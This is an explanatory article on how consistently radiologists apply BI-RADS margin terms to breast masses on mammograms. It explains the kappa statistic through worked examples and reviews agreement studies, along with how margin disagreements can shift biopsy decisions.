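# How far radiologists agree on the margins of breast masses, and what the published kappa values show

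## Breast masses, their margins and the kappa statistic

A mammogram is an X-ray image of the breast. Radiologists read mammograms mainly to find cancer, and one sign they look for is a mass, a lesion that takes up space and bulges outward. They describe the edge of a mass, called the margin, with a term from a short standard list. The choice of term matters because masses with some kinds of margin turn out to be cancer far more often than masses with others.

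Since 1996, researchers have measured how often two radiologists give the same mass the same margin term. Most report the result as a kappa value, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. Published values for margins run from about 0.40 to 0.65. Researchers interpret these values quite differently, and the terms radiologists choose from and the way kappa is calculated help explain why.

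### What a mammogram shows

Fat lets most X-rays through and looks dark on a mammogram. The glands, ducts and supporting tissue of the breast, together called fibroglandular tissue, absorb more and look pale gray or white. Most masses, benign or malignant, look pale too, so a mass stands out in a fatty breast but can be hidden by tissue of similar brightness in a dense one.

An ordinary mammogram also flattens the breast into a two-dimensional image, so normal tissue above or below a mass can hide part of its edge. Partly for this reason, a standard examination includes two views of each breast from different angles. Tomosynthesis, a newer form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices, reduces the overlap.

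A screening mammogram is for a woman with no symptoms. According to StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, anyone with a lump, pain, discharge or a worrying screening result needs a diagnostic mammogram. A radiologist supervises this exam directly so that all the necessary images are taken before the patient leaves. These can include magnified views and views that compress one small area more firmly, both of which can make the edge of a mass easier to see.

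### Where the terms come from

The standard terms come from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, which the American College of Radiology first issued in the early 1990s. *The ACR BI-RADS Experience* (Burnside, Sickles and colleagues, 2009) traces the system to complaints in the 1980s that mammography reports were hard to understand and indecisive. The College's committee wanted terms that helped separate benign from malignant findings, and it drew on earlier experiments with lists of image features. In one experiment, six radiologists read 150 cases, and carefully cataloging features brought generalists up to the level of mammography specialists.

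A 1994 editorial, which Burnside and colleagues quote, argued that "expertise is the heart of the problem, not terminology." The BI-RADS authors replied that without standard terms nobody could collect the data needed to improve. Studies of agreement also depend on standard terms, because researchers can count agreements only when radiologists choose from the same list.

A BI-RADS report ends with a numbered final assessment category that determines what happens next. Category 3, "probably benign," means the likelihood of cancer is no more than 2 percent, and usually leads to follow-up imaging in six months. Category 4, "suspicious," covers likelihoods above 2 percent and up to 95 percent, and category 5, "highly suggestive of malignancy," covers anything higher. Both lead to a tissue diagnosis, normally by biopsy. Radiologists choose the category by weighing the margin together with the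 shape, the density, any associated findings and the patient's history, with no formula for converting descriptive terms into a category. StatPearls lists an irregular, spiculated, high-density mass as the most worrying combination of features. It lists a circumscribed mass that can't be felt, seen on a woman's first mammogram, as one of the few findings that qualify for category 3.

### Mass, shape and margin

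The *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), the American College of Radiology's checklist for the newest version of BI-RADS (v2025), defines a mass as three-dimensional and occupying space. The radiologist must see it on two different views or on consecutive tomosynthesis slices. All or part of its contour curves outward, and if it is denser than fat, it is denser in the center than toward the edge. These conditions separate a mass from an asymmetry, a patch of extra tissue that typically has an inward-curving contour and often has fat mixed through it.

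The form offers four choices for shape, meaning the overall outline of the mass. An oval mass is elliptical, with one axis longer than the others, and a round mass is spherical. A lobulated mass has one or more indentations and an undulating contour. An irregular mass fits none of these descriptions and has protrusions at acute angles. The 2013 edition of BI-RADS had only three shapes, and, according to the Radiology Assistant's *Bi-RADS for Mammography and Ultrasound 2013*, an oval mass could include two or three lobulations.

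The margin of a mass is how its edge gives way to the tissue around it. Margin is easy to confuse with shape, because a radiologist judges both by looking at the same boundary. Tracing the mass with a thick marker would preserve its shape but erase most of what the radiologist needs to judge its margin. An oval mass can have an edge that is crisp all the way round or one that fades into its surroundings, and only the margin term distinguishes the two.

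The v2025 form has four margin terms.

| Margin term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Circumscribed | At least 75% of the edge is sharply demarcated, with an abrupt transition to the surrounding tissue |
| Obscured | Overlying or adjacent fibroglandular tissue hides 25% or more of the edge, but the visible part is circumscribed |
| Indistinct | The whole edge, or any portion of it, has no clear demarcation from the surrounding tissue |
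| Spiculated | Lines radiate from the mass |

A mass is circumscribed if 80 percent of its edge is sharp and normal tissue hides the other 20 percent, but it is obscured if normal tissue hides 40 percent. "Obscured" therefore partly describes the image, since the hidden part of the edge could look like anything. Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, add the rule that a radiologist should call an edge circumscribed if it looks obscured on the ordinary mammogram but circumscribed on tomosynthesis.

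If 80 percent of a mass's edge is sharp and the remaining 20 percent is in plain view but fades into its surroundings, the margin is indistinct, even though the 75 percent threshold in the definition of circumscribed, read alone, would seem to admit it. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS Atlas Preface*, written for the 2013 edition, states that a partly circumscribed and partly indistinct margin counts as indistinct because the indistinct part is more worrisome. The words "any portion" in the current definition of indistinct have the same effect. To apply the terms correctly, a reader therefore has to decide how much of the edge is unclear and why it is unclear.

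Until 2025, BI-RADS had a fifth margin term, microlobulated, for an edge with small, closely spaced undulations. Kaplan and Aydemir (2026), in *How Does ACR BI-RADS v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach*, note that the 2013 edition treated it as a suspicious sign. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) drops the term to avoid confusion with the shape term "lobulated" and instructs radiologists to call such margins indistinct. Radiologists still use "microlobulated" for ultrasound. In agreement studies that followed the 2013 edition, radiologists could choose from all five margin terms.

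A spiculated edge suggests cancer because many cancers grow into the surrounding tissue and provoke a scar-like reaction that pulls strands of that tissue toward the tumor. Cysts and most benign solid lumps push the tissue aside as they grow and keep a smooth boundary, so a circumscribed edge usually does not suggest cancer.

The risk of malignancy differs greatly by margin type. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital breast tomosynthesis in combination with 2D mammography* reports the tissue diagnoses of 258 masses, grouped by margin. Of the 92 spiculated masses, 89 (96.7 percent) were malignant, compared with 10 of the 102 circumscribed masses (9.8 percent). Microlobulated masses fell between them, with 32 of 44 malignant.

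The other two groups were too small to support much of a conclusion. Cancers made up 11 of the 13 obscured masses and 2 of the 7 indistinct ones. The 2025 wording would put the microlobulated and indistinct masses in one group, in which 34 of 51, or two thirds, were malignant. More than half of all the masses in the study were cancers, a far higher share than in screening, so the percentages do not apply to a woman with a mass on her screening mammogram. The finding that spiculated masses were more often malignant than circumscribed ones is much safer to generalize than the percentages.

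The malignancy rate also varied with shape. In the same study, 120 of 132 irregular masses were malignant, compared with 17 of 73 oval ones and 7 of 53 round ones.

### From matching labels to kappa

In an agreement study, several radiologists, called readers, label the same set of masses without seeing one another's answers. Agreement between readers is how consistently different readers give the same mass the same term. Agreement within a reader is how consistently one reader gives a mass the same term on a second reading, usually after enough time to forget the first. According to Warrens (2014), in *New Interpretations of Cohen's Kappa*, researchers hope to learn from such a comparison whether the definitions are clear and whether the people using them can apply them. High agreement does not mean that the labels are correct, since two readers can make the same mistake.

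The obvious measure is the percentage of masses on which the readers match. Its weakness is that readers can match often without any skill. Imagine two readers who never open the images. Each writes "circumscribed" for 80 masses out of 100, picked at random, and "spiculated" for the other 20. On average they will both write "circumscribed" for 64 masses and both write "spiculated" for 4, so they will agree on about 68 percent of the set. Kappa removes this part of the agreement:

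kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the amount by which the readers' agreement exceeded chance, divided by the most by which it could have. For the two readers who never looked, observed and chance agreement are both about 0.68, so kappa is about 0.

For a fuller example, suppose two readers, A and B, each label the same 100 masses circumscribed, indistinct or spiculated. The table's rows are A's labels and its columns are B's.

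| | B: circumscribed | B: indistinct | B: spiculated | Total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: circumscribed | 32 | 7 | 1 | 40 |
| A: indistinct | 8 | 22 | 5 | 35 |
| A: spiculated | 0 | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| Total for B | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

The readers agree on the masses along the diagonal, 32 + 22 + 19 = 73, so observed agreement is 0.73. Chance agreement is calculated from the totals. A and B each call 40 percent of the masses circumscribed, so if their choices were independent, both would pick that term for 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the masses. The same calculation gives 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 for indistinct and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for spiculated. Chance agreement is the sum of the three products, 0.345. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.345) / (1 − 0.345) = 0.385 / 0.655 = 0.59.

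The readers agreed on 73 percent of the masses, and a kappa of 0.59 means that this was 59 percent of the way from chance agreement to complete agreement. If they had agreed less often than expected by chance, kappa would have been negative, and with these totals it could have been as low as −0.53.

Chance agreement is the amount of agreement that would arise if each reader used each margin label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels independently of the other reader. The term does not imply that radiologists guess. How often readers use each label depends partly on which masses are in the study, so the mix of cases can shift kappa even when the readers are equally skilled.

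This basic form of kappa also treats all disagreements equally. The one mass that A called circumscribed and B called spiculated counts as much as each of the 15 on which the readers split between circumscribed and indistinct. Researchers can use a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses, but they first have to decide which disagreements qualify.

### Kappa for a single term

A single kappa for the whole list can obscure differences in agreement between terms, so researchers often calculate a term-by-term kappa. Warrens describes how the researcher picks one term, merges the rest into "all others," and calculates kappa for the resulting two-by-two table.

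In the example, both readers called 32 masses circumscribed and neither called 52 circumscribed, so they agreed on whether a mass was circumscribed in 84 of the 100 cases. Chance agreement is 0.40 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.52, and kappa is 0.32 / 0.48, or 0.67. The same steps give 0.68 for spiculated but only 0.43 for indistinct. The two readers agree about equally well on the clear cases at either end, circumscribed and spiculated, but one reader or the other chose "indistinct" for 26 of the 27 masses on which they disagreed.

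Warrens shows that the overall kappa is a weighted average of the term-by-term values. When the readers' totals match, as they do here, the weight for each term is the share of masses with that label multiplied by the share without it. The weights are 0.24 for circumscribed, 0.2275 for indistinct and 0.1875 for spiculated, and the weighted average is again 0.59. The overall kappa therefore lies between the lowest and highest term-by-term values, but it does not show how far apart they are. Warrens recommends reporting the separate values whenever the pattern of disagreement is of interest.

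### More than two readers

The formula above, Cohen's kappa, compares two readers. Many studies of mammograms have more than two, and there are two common ways to extend the formula to them.

One is Fleiss's kappa, which pools the readers. For each mass, the researcher calculates the proportion of reader pairs that agree. If three of five readers call a mass circumscribed and two call it indistinct, three of the ten possible pairs agree on "circumscribed" and one agrees on "indistinct," so agreement for that mass is 4 out of 10, or 0.40. The average over all the masses is the observed agreement. For chance agreement, the researcher takes each term's share of all the labels given, squares the shares and adds them up. Both figures then go into the same formula as before. Fleiss also devised a version for single terms.

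With only two readers, this method gives Scott's pi, which Warrens notes is never higher than Cohen's kappa. The two statistics are equal when both readers use each term the same number of times. Pi is lower than kappa when one reader favors a term that the other avoids.

The other way is to calculate Cohen's kappa for every pair of readers and take the average. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment*, a study of how ergonomists rate repetitive hand work, used a variant of this approach. Its advantage is that it shows how much agreement varies from pair to pair, but this is lost when a study publishes only the average. An average of 0.50 could come from ten pairs that are all near 0.50, or from some pairs at 0.30 and others at 0.70.

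For agreement within a reader the two-reader formula needs no extension. The first and second readings simply take the places of A and B.

### The intraclass correlation

Kappa suits categories, but when readers give numbers, such as the diameter of a mass or a percentage chance of cancer, researchers usually report an intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between the things measured, so a value near 1 means that the readers add little noise. For example, if real differences in diameter between masses account for a variance of 36 square millimeters, and differences between readers and random error add another 4, the intraclass correlation is 36 / 40, or 0.90.

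Intraclass correlation and kappa are both common in radiology. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging* (Quinn, Tryposkiadis and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 79 studies of agreement between readers of medical images, of which 41 used intraclass correlations and 31 used kappa. Different types of intraclass correlation can give different results from the same data, but only 19 of the 41 studies reported which type they used.

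*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) cites earlier proofs that kappa is directly analogous to the intraclass correlation and can serve the same purpose for categories. But a kappa of 0.60 for margin terms is not interchangeable with an intraclass correlation of 0.60 for a numerical score, because the readers are doing different tasks.

### What counts as good agreement

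Radiologists still describe kappa values with labels from Landis and Koch, who called agreement poor below 0, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect from 0.81 to 1. On this scale, the 0.59 in the example is moderate.

The cut-offs are conventions that Landis and Koch introduced to discuss one set of data. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, reviewed the records of patients who might have multiple sclerosis and sorted them into four levels of certainty. They agreed on 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients, which gives kappa values of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch offered the labels as useful benchmarks for that discussion. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not derive them from evidence about how much disagreement does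 harm.

Other statisticians chose different cutoffs. *Classification of distal radius fractures in children*, a study of agreement on wrist fractures, presents three such scales side by side. Fleiss's scale labels everything from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good," a range that Landis and Koch split between moderate and substantial. Labels also vary between statistics. *Bifactor exploratory structural equation modeling* uses Koo and Li's scale for intraclass correlations, on which 0.70 is moderate, while a kappa of 0.70 is substantial on Landis and Koch's.

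Quinn and colleagues criticize researchers' reliance on the Landis and Koch labels because the cut-offs are unrelated to clinical importance. They also found little relation between kappa values and researchers' conclusions. Among the studies that recommended a test or described agreement as good, kappa ranged from −0.05 to 1.00.

The labels are a particular problem for breast masses because the published kappa values for margins fall on both sides of the boundaries between labels. A kappa of 0.40 is fair, 0.50 is moderate and 0.65 is substantial, so a small change can move a study from one label to the next. Suppose readers A and B had settled two of their 27 disagreements, one over a mass that A called circumscribed and B called indistinct, and one the reverse, with their totals unchanged. Kappa would have risen from 0.59 to 0.62, and their agreement would have gone from moderate to substantial.

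## The view that radiologists agree well enough for the terms to be useful

Some researchers conclude from kappa values of around 0.5 or 0.6 that the BI-RADS terms are useful. They accept that two radiologists will often describe the same mass differently, but argue that a shared vocabulary can still help and that radiologists use the clearest terms fairly consistently.

This argument depends partly on what the vocabulary is for. According to Burnside and colleagues, the BI-RADS authors answered their 1994 critic by describing it as a tool for communicating with the patient's doctors. They said it would give those doctors concise descriptions in words they understood and encourage orderly reasoning. If one radiologist calls a mass spiculated and another calls it indistinct, the two readings count as a complete disagreement in the kappa calculation, but the patient's doctor learns from either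 word that the edge looks suspicious.

A standard list of terms also removes differences that are only in wording. Burnside and colleagues give the example of radiologists who write "stellate" where BI-RADS uses "spiculated." Anyone searching reports for "spiculated" would miss the masses described as "stellate." They concede that variability between readers "remains a challenge," so the dispute is about how much variability the system can have and still be useful.

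### The first measurements

Baker, Kornguth and Floyd (*Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System Standardized Mammography Lexicon*, 1996) asked five radiologists to describe the lesions in 60 abnormal mammographic examinations. The readers worked independently and chose one term from each of eight categories. Three categories described masses (margin, shape and density) and three described calcifications, small calcium deposits that can also be a sign of cancer. The other two were "associated findings" and "special cases." Each reader also rated the significance of every lesion on a five-point scale, and one of the five read all the cases twice.

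For the mass and calcification categories, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 between readers and from 0.57 to 0.84 for the reader who reread the cases. Kappa for the other two categories was much lower, from −0.02 to 0.38, partly because few lesions belonged in them.

Baker, Kornguth and Floyd called the agreement on masses and calcifications substantial, although a kappa of 0.50 is only moderate on the Landis and Koch scale. They were more cautious overall, judging BI-RADS "moderately successful" as a standardized language and suggesting that some terms should be reviewed.

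The ranges for agreement within one reader and between readers are similar, which supports the favorable view. If radiologists disagreed mainly because each understood the terms differently, a reader would match their own earlier answers much more often than a colleague's. The small gap suggests instead that many disagreements involve lesions that could reasonably be described in more than one way. Ratings of significance, however, varied little within the one reader and moderately between readers. Radiologists may have stable personal thresholds for concern even when their own descriptions vary.

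This evidence is thin, however, because all the repeat readings came from one person. The ends of that reader's range have uncertainties of 0.07 and 0.09, about three times those for agreement between readers. Comparing the two ranges also can't show whether the gap was small for margins in particular.

The study's abstract contains no separate kappa for margin or shape. Two later papers about a computer program that classifies mass margins, *IAIA-BL* (2021) and *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), both give the 1996 result for margins as 0.61 to 0.65. Those numbers fit within the published range of 0.50 to 0.77, but that range is too wide to confirm them. A range for a single category is also a little odd, since Baker, Kornguth and Floyd calculated kappa category by category. The 0.61 to 0.65 figure is therefore plausible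 but secondhand, and a weak basis for any argument that depends on its exact value.

### Different descriptions, similar predictions

If two different descriptions contain much the same information about cancer, they should lead to similar predictions. Baker, Kornguth and colleagues (1996) tested this idea in *Artificial neural network*, a companion paper to their 1996 agreement study that also used five radiologists and 60 lesions. They entered the radiologists' BI-RADS terms and the patients' histories into a neural network, a program that had learned from earlier cases how to weigh such information, and used it to predict the result of each biopsy.

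All 60 lesions had gone to biopsy, and 23 were cancer. The network would have sent 35 to 40 of them to biopsy, including all 23 cancers, and spared 20 to 25 of the 37 benign lesions. Its predictions also varied significantly less from reader to reader than the radiologists' interpretations.

Small disagreements need not change the result of a program like this, because no single term determines it. If two readers agree that a mass is irregular and dense, but one calls its margin "indistinct" and the other "microlobulated," the predictions may differ slightly and still fall on the same side of the biopsy threshold. Part of the improvement, however, comes from including the patient's history rather than from the terms. The history is the same whoever reads the mammogram, so it brings the predictions closer together. The sample was also small, and a method that misses none of 23 cancers could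 still have a true miss rate of up to about 12 percent.

Singh, Maxwell and colleagues (2011), in *Computer-aided classification of breast masses*, repeated the exercise with more readers. Seven breast imaging specialists and ten trainee radiologists each described 50 lesions using 11 BI-RADS descriptors, which gave 850 descriptions. A statistical model combined the descriptors and the patient's age into one score, with weights based on 1,005 earlier cases.

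The trainees and the specialists differed significantly on six descriptors, and on five of those the trainees varied more among themselves. But the model worked about equally well with either group's descriptions. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.96 with the specialists' descriptions and 0.94 with the trainees'. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

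Singh and colleagues also estimated that if readers followed the model's advice on biopsy, kappa for their recommendations would rise from 0.21 to 0.61 among specialists and from 0.09 to 0.53 among trainees. High agreement alone does not show that the advice is good, since a model that recommended a biopsy for everyone would produce perfect agreement. Following this model's advice would also have caught every cancer and correctly cleared more of the benign lesions, although the specialists' gain, from 34 to 43 percent, was not statistically significant.

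These results are good evidence that descriptions can be informative even when they don't fully match, since a model using the specialists' descriptions separated cancers from benign lesions very well. The results are less reassuring about unaided practice, because the specialists' own biopsy recommendations agreed only slightly better than chance.

An earlier system from the same research group did poorly when it required descriptions to match exactly. Floyd (1999), in *Computer Aided Breast cancer Diagnosis*, observed that two radiologists often describe a lesion in similar but not identical terms, and that this can make a model unstable. Floyd's program searched 500 biopsied lesions for cases that matched a new one on six findings, and reported the share that had been malignant. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77. At a setting that caught 98 percent of cancers, the program classified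 only about 1 percent of benign lesions as benign.

Disagreement between readers can't fully explain that result, because a database of 500 cases may hold few exact matches for a given lesion. But the result fits the view that BI-RADS terms work best when a person or program weighs them together and allows for inexact matches.

### Agreement on margin and shape

Ten years after the first measurements, *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography* (Lazarus, Mainiero and colleagues, 2006) measured agreement on the terms in the fourth edition of BI-RADS, published in 2003. Five radiologists described 94 consecutive lesions from 91 women who had undergone biopsy, and gave each lesion a final assessment. There were 59 masses, 32 sets of calcifications and three masses with calcifications, and 30 of the lesions were malignant.

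The study included 62 masses, but the mammographic results probably cover fewer. The group's earlier conference abstract, *BI-RADS Lexicon (4th edition) for Ultrasound and Mammography* (2004), states that the readers assessed 52 lesions on both mammography and ultrasound, 32 on mammography alone and 10 on ultrasound alone. The matching numbers suggest that the 32 lesions assessed only on mammography were the 32 sets of calcifications, which would mean the readers described 52 masses on mammograms.

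Kappa was 0.48 for margin and also 0.48 for shape.

The margin kappa of 0.48 is easier to picture as a percentage. If each of the five margin terms made up 20 percent of all labels, two readers would match on about 20 percent of masses by chance, and a kappa of 0.48 would mean they matched on about 58 percent overall. The real shares were surely unequal, which would change these percentages.

Some of the disagreements that lower kappa matter less than others. Oval and round masses are both more often benign, so confusing the two usually doesn't change the level of suspicion much. Confusing "obscured" with "indistinct" is more serious, because only "indistinct" describes an edge that looks suspicious in itself.

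Margin and shape were among the better categories in the study. Kappa was 0.50 for the distribution of calcifications, 0.32 for their description and 0.18 for the density of a mass. Yet density was one of the six findings that Floyd's group had kept for its program because they contributed significantly to predicting cancer. Margin was also one of the six, but shape was not. A description can evidently help predict cancer even if radiologists often disagree about it, although better agreement would presumably make it more helpful.

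### Whether the agreement was "good"

Lazarus and colleagues concluded that agreement with the new terminology "is good and validates the US lexicon," where "US" stands for ultrasound. "Good" is a generous description of the agreement on mammographic margins, for which kappa was 0.48. That value is moderate on the Landis and Koch scale and in the lower part of the range Fleiss called "fair to good." Because it covers all the margin terms together, it also can't show whether the readers used the clearest ones consistently.

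The conclusion fits the ultrasound results better. Kappa was 0.61 for lesion orientation, 0.66 for shape and 0.69 for boundary, but only 0.40 for margin and 0.29 for echo pattern. In the 2004 abstract, the group drew a narrower conclusion from the same figures, that agreement was moderate to excellent for the ultrasound terms and higher than for the mammographic ones. The conclusion of the 2006 abstract omits that comparison.

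The label for the same kappa values, 0.61 to 0.69, also changed from "excellent" in 2004 to "substantial" in 2006. Both abstracts call the kappa of 0.40 for ultrasound margins moderate. On the Landis and Koch scale, 0.40 is the highest value that counts as fair, but the unrounded value could fall in either category.

### From terms to final assessments

Radiologists agreed less on the final assessment than on margins, with a kappa of 0.28, but their assessments still separated lesions by how likely they were to be malignant. The fourth edition had divided category 4 into three, and the share of assessments that were of malignant lesions rose from 6 percent in category 4a to 15 percent in 4b and 53 percent in 4c. In category 5 the share was 91 percent.

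People who hold the favorable view would expect this pattern, but it describes averages over all five readers. Five readers assessing 30 cancers should have produced 150 assessments, but categories 4 and 5 together contain 142. Unless some assessments were missing, readers placed cancers in lower categories the other eight times and so did not classify them as suspicious.

### Agreement on the clearest terms

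Testing the other half of the favorable view, that radiologists use the clearest terms consistently, requires kappa values for single terms. *Accuracy of mammographic findings in breast cancer* (Nascimento, Silva and Maciel, 2010), a Brazilian study, reports a few. Two specialists, each with more than ten years of experience, used the fourth edition without special training to describe masses in 115 patients referred for biopsy. Kappa was 0.66 for margin and 0.40 for shape. Among single terms, it was 0.70 for "spiculated" and 0.32 for the shape term "oval." The value for "spiculated" supports the claim about clear terms, but the paper gives no kappa for "circumscribed," the clear term at the benign end.

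The overall kappa for margins is well above the 0.48 that Lazarus and colleagues found, but it should be interpreted cautiously. The paper's list of margin terms omits "obscured," so the two readers may have had one fewer term to disagree about. One sentence in the results also gives 0.40 as the kappa for margins, but the abstract and the table both give that value for shape. The same passage reports 0.38 for microlobulated margins, which may also be a value for shape, because the paper uses "microlobulated" as another name for an irregular shape.

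The study is most useful for showing what each radiologist's terms meant in practice. Of the masses that the first reader called spiculated, 90 percent were malignant, compared with 83 percent for the second reader. Of those they called indistinct, 24.5 and 25.4 percent were malignant. Of those they called circumscribed, 84 and 80 percent were benign. The two radiologists sometimes chose different terms for the same mass, but a doctor could have drawn nearly the same conclusion from a given term whichever of them used it.

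Their final assessments were much less alike. The first reader placed 49 of the 115 masses in category 4 or 5, and the second placed 79. The first reader's 49 included 33 of the 48 cancers and 16 benign masses that would have been sent to biopsy. The second reader's 79 included 42 of the cancers and 37 benign masses that would have been sent to biopsy.

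## The view that disagreement is large and affects decisions about patients

Other researchers view the kappa values less favorably and treat disagreements like the one between the two Brazilian specialists' final assessments as the main finding. They argue that experienced radiologists often describe the same mass differently, and that these differences affect the decision that matters most to the patient, whether to investigate now or wait.

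### Five experienced readers

In *Breast imaging reporting and data system*, Berg (2000) tested both parts of this argument by having five experienced mammographers describe and assess 103 screening mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. For 86 of the mammograms, including 23 that showed cancer, the readers also had a diagnostic evaluation. None of the readers had specific training in BI-RADS. This may have lowered their agreement, since a one-day course later improved other radiologists' descriptions, according to the AuntMinnie radiology news story *One-day BI-RADS course improves feature analysis in breast imaging* (2002).

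After diagnostic evaluation, the readers agreed well on what type of lesion each mammogram showed, with a kappa of 0.75. They agreed much less on the features of masses, with kappas of 0.40 for borders, 0.40 for density and 0.28 for shape. Kappa for the final assessment was 0.37, a little higher than the 0.28 in *BI-RADS lexicon for US and mammography*.

Berg also grouped the assessments by whether the radiologist would act right away, with a biopsy or more imaging (categories 0, 4 and 5), or wait for routine screening or a follow-up examination (categories 1, 2 and 3). Category 0 means that the radiologist needs more images before deciding. All five readers made the same choice for 47 of the 86 lesions, or 55 percent.

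Unanimity among five people is a demanding standard, however. On each of the other 39 lesions, the readers must have split either four to one, with 6 of the 10 possible pairs agreeing, or three to two, with 4 of the 10 agreeing. Across all 86 lesions, two readers picked at random would therefore have agreed between 73 and 82 percent of the time. This is well above the 55 percent rate of unanimity, but two experienced radiologists would still have given opposite advice on 18 to 27 percent of the lesions.

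"Acting" includes asking for one more image, so the 55 percent is not a rate of agreement on biopsy. The figure covers calcifications and other findings as well as masses, so it doesn't show how many of the 39 splits began with a disagreement about a margin. The same readers differed a good deal on both margins and management, but the study does not show that one disagreement caused the other.

Two months later, the five readers each reviewed 13 of the screening mammograms again. Eleven of these had a diagnostic evaluation, which gives 55 repeat interpretations. In 47 of them (85 percent), the reader made the same choice between acting and waiting as before. Kappa for the final assessment averaged 0.60 within readers, compared with 0.37 between them.

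This gap fits the idea, already suggested by Baker, Kornguth and Floyd's results, that radiologists have steady personal thresholds for concern. Berg's repeat readings came from all five readers instead of one, but each reread at most 13 mammograms. The kappa values for individual readers ran from 0.35 to 1.0, and one or two changed answers could change a reader's kappa considerably.

Berg concluded that variability was "substantial" in both description and management. Landis and Koch use the same word for fairly high agreement, which is a little confusing. On their scale, the kappa values of 0.40 for margins and 0.37 for the final assessment both indicate only fair agreement.

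### How a margin term leads to a biopsy

A margin term affects the biopsy decision by moving the radiologist's estimate of the likelihood of cancer from one assessment category's range to another.

*The Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System*, published by Liberman, Abramson and colleagues in 1998, gave early figures on how much particular terms should change that estimate. Surgeons had biopsied all 492 lesions in the study, none of which could be felt, and 225 were cancer. Of the lesions with spiculated margins, 81 percent were malignant, as were 73 percent of those with an irregular shape. Cancer was also much more common in category 5 (105 of 129 lesions) than in category 4 (120 of 355). All 225 cancers were in those two categories, so none of the eight lesions in category 3 was malignant.

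A study of biopsied lesions leaves out the masses that radiologists thought safe to watch, so it tends to overstate the cancer risk attached to each term, especially terms for benign-looking masses. *The Positive Predictive Value of Mass Descriptors among Consecutive Diagnostic Mammograms* (Woods, Lindstrom and Burnside, 2009) avoided this by including every mass without calcifications that nine radiologists had described on consecutive diagnostic mammograms over two years. The radiologists chose their terms before anyone knew the outcome. Of the 2,230 masses, 137 (6.1 percent) were malignant.

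For each margin term, the table lists the share of masses that were malignant and the subdivision of category 4 that covers that likelihood of cancer on the American College of Radiology's 2025 form.

| Margin term | Share malignant | Matching category |
|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed | 2.4% | 4A (above 2%, up to 10%) |
| Obscured | 5.8% | 4A |
| Indistinct | 16.0% | 4B (above 10%, up to 50%) |
| Microlobulated | 28.1% | 4B |
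| Spiculated | 62% | 4C (above 50%, below 95%) |

The malignancy rates in the table are averages over masses that also differed in features other than their margins. Even the rate for circumscribed masses is slightly above the 2 percent limit for category 3, so every mass would be biopsied if these averages were the only guide. But only 0.3 percent of the masses that had not changed since an earlier mammogram were malignant, compared with 8 percent of those that had grown. None of the low-density masses was malignant, compared with 19.6 percent of the high-density ones. The risk for a circumscribed mass with no other worrying features can easily be below 2 percent. An indistinct margin raises the initial estimate so much that the other features would have to be very reassuring to bring it below that limit.

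In a more recent series, recalled circumscribed masses were more often cancer in women who had been screened before. *The dilemma of recalling well-circumscribed masses in a screening population* (Geertse, van der Waal and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,860 women whom radiologists in one Dutch screening region recalled for further assessment between 2014 and 2019. Of these women, 2,133 were recalled for a circumscribed mass. The mass was cancer in 14 of 696 women at their first screening (2.0 percent) and in 152 of 1,437 at a later one (10.6 percent).

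The difference is probably because radiologists have earlier mammograms for comparison only at later screenings. At a first screening, a radiologist may recall a woman for a mass that has been there unchanged for years. At later ones, the radiologist can pick out masses that are new or growing. Geertse and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 earlier studies. Cancer was found in 0 to 2 percent of circumscribed masses kept under surveillance, and in 10 to 12 percent of solitary circumscribed masses that were new or had grown.

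### One mass with two labels

The disagreement that most affects the biopsy decision is between "circumscribed" and "indistinct." For example, a 45-year-old woman's first mammogram might show a single oval mass that nobody can feel, 9 millimeters long and no denser than normal glandular tissue. About 80 percent of its edge is sharp. Reader A thinks overlapping tissue hides the other 20 percent, and calls the margin circumscribed. Reader B thinks that part is visible and fades into the surrounding tissue, and calls the margin indistinct.

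Both readers have applied the definitions correctly to what they believe they see. On a first mammogram, Reader A sees a solitary, circumscribed mass that can't be felt, which is a standard example of category 3, so the woman returns in six months. Reader B sees a margin that may be a sign of a tumor growing into the surrounding tissue, as Schijf and Smithuis explain in *BI-RADS v2025 Manual*. Reader B therefore chooses category 4, and the woman has a biopsy.

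Her risk is the same whichever reader is on duty. The figures of 2.4 percent for reader A's term and 16 percent for reader B's come from the series by Woods and colleagues, in which the radiologist who read each mass chose its term, and they average over clear and doubtful cases. A mass on which two readers disagree probably has a risk somewhere in between. If that risk is 8 percent, then among 1,000 women with such a mass, following reader A's advice would delay the diagnosis of 80 cancers by about six months, and following reader B's would lead to biopsies for 920 women with benign masses.

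It is hard to say how much harm the delay does. *Six-month Follow-up Appropriate for BI-RADS 3 Findings on Mammography* (2020), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports on 43,628 women whom radiologists had placed in category 3 after a recall from screening. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 810 of them (1.9 percent) within two years, mostly at or just after the six-month visit. About a third of the 810 had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not invaded the surrounding tissue. Of the invasive cancers that doctors diagnosed within six months and checked for spread, 12 percent had reached the lymph nodes.

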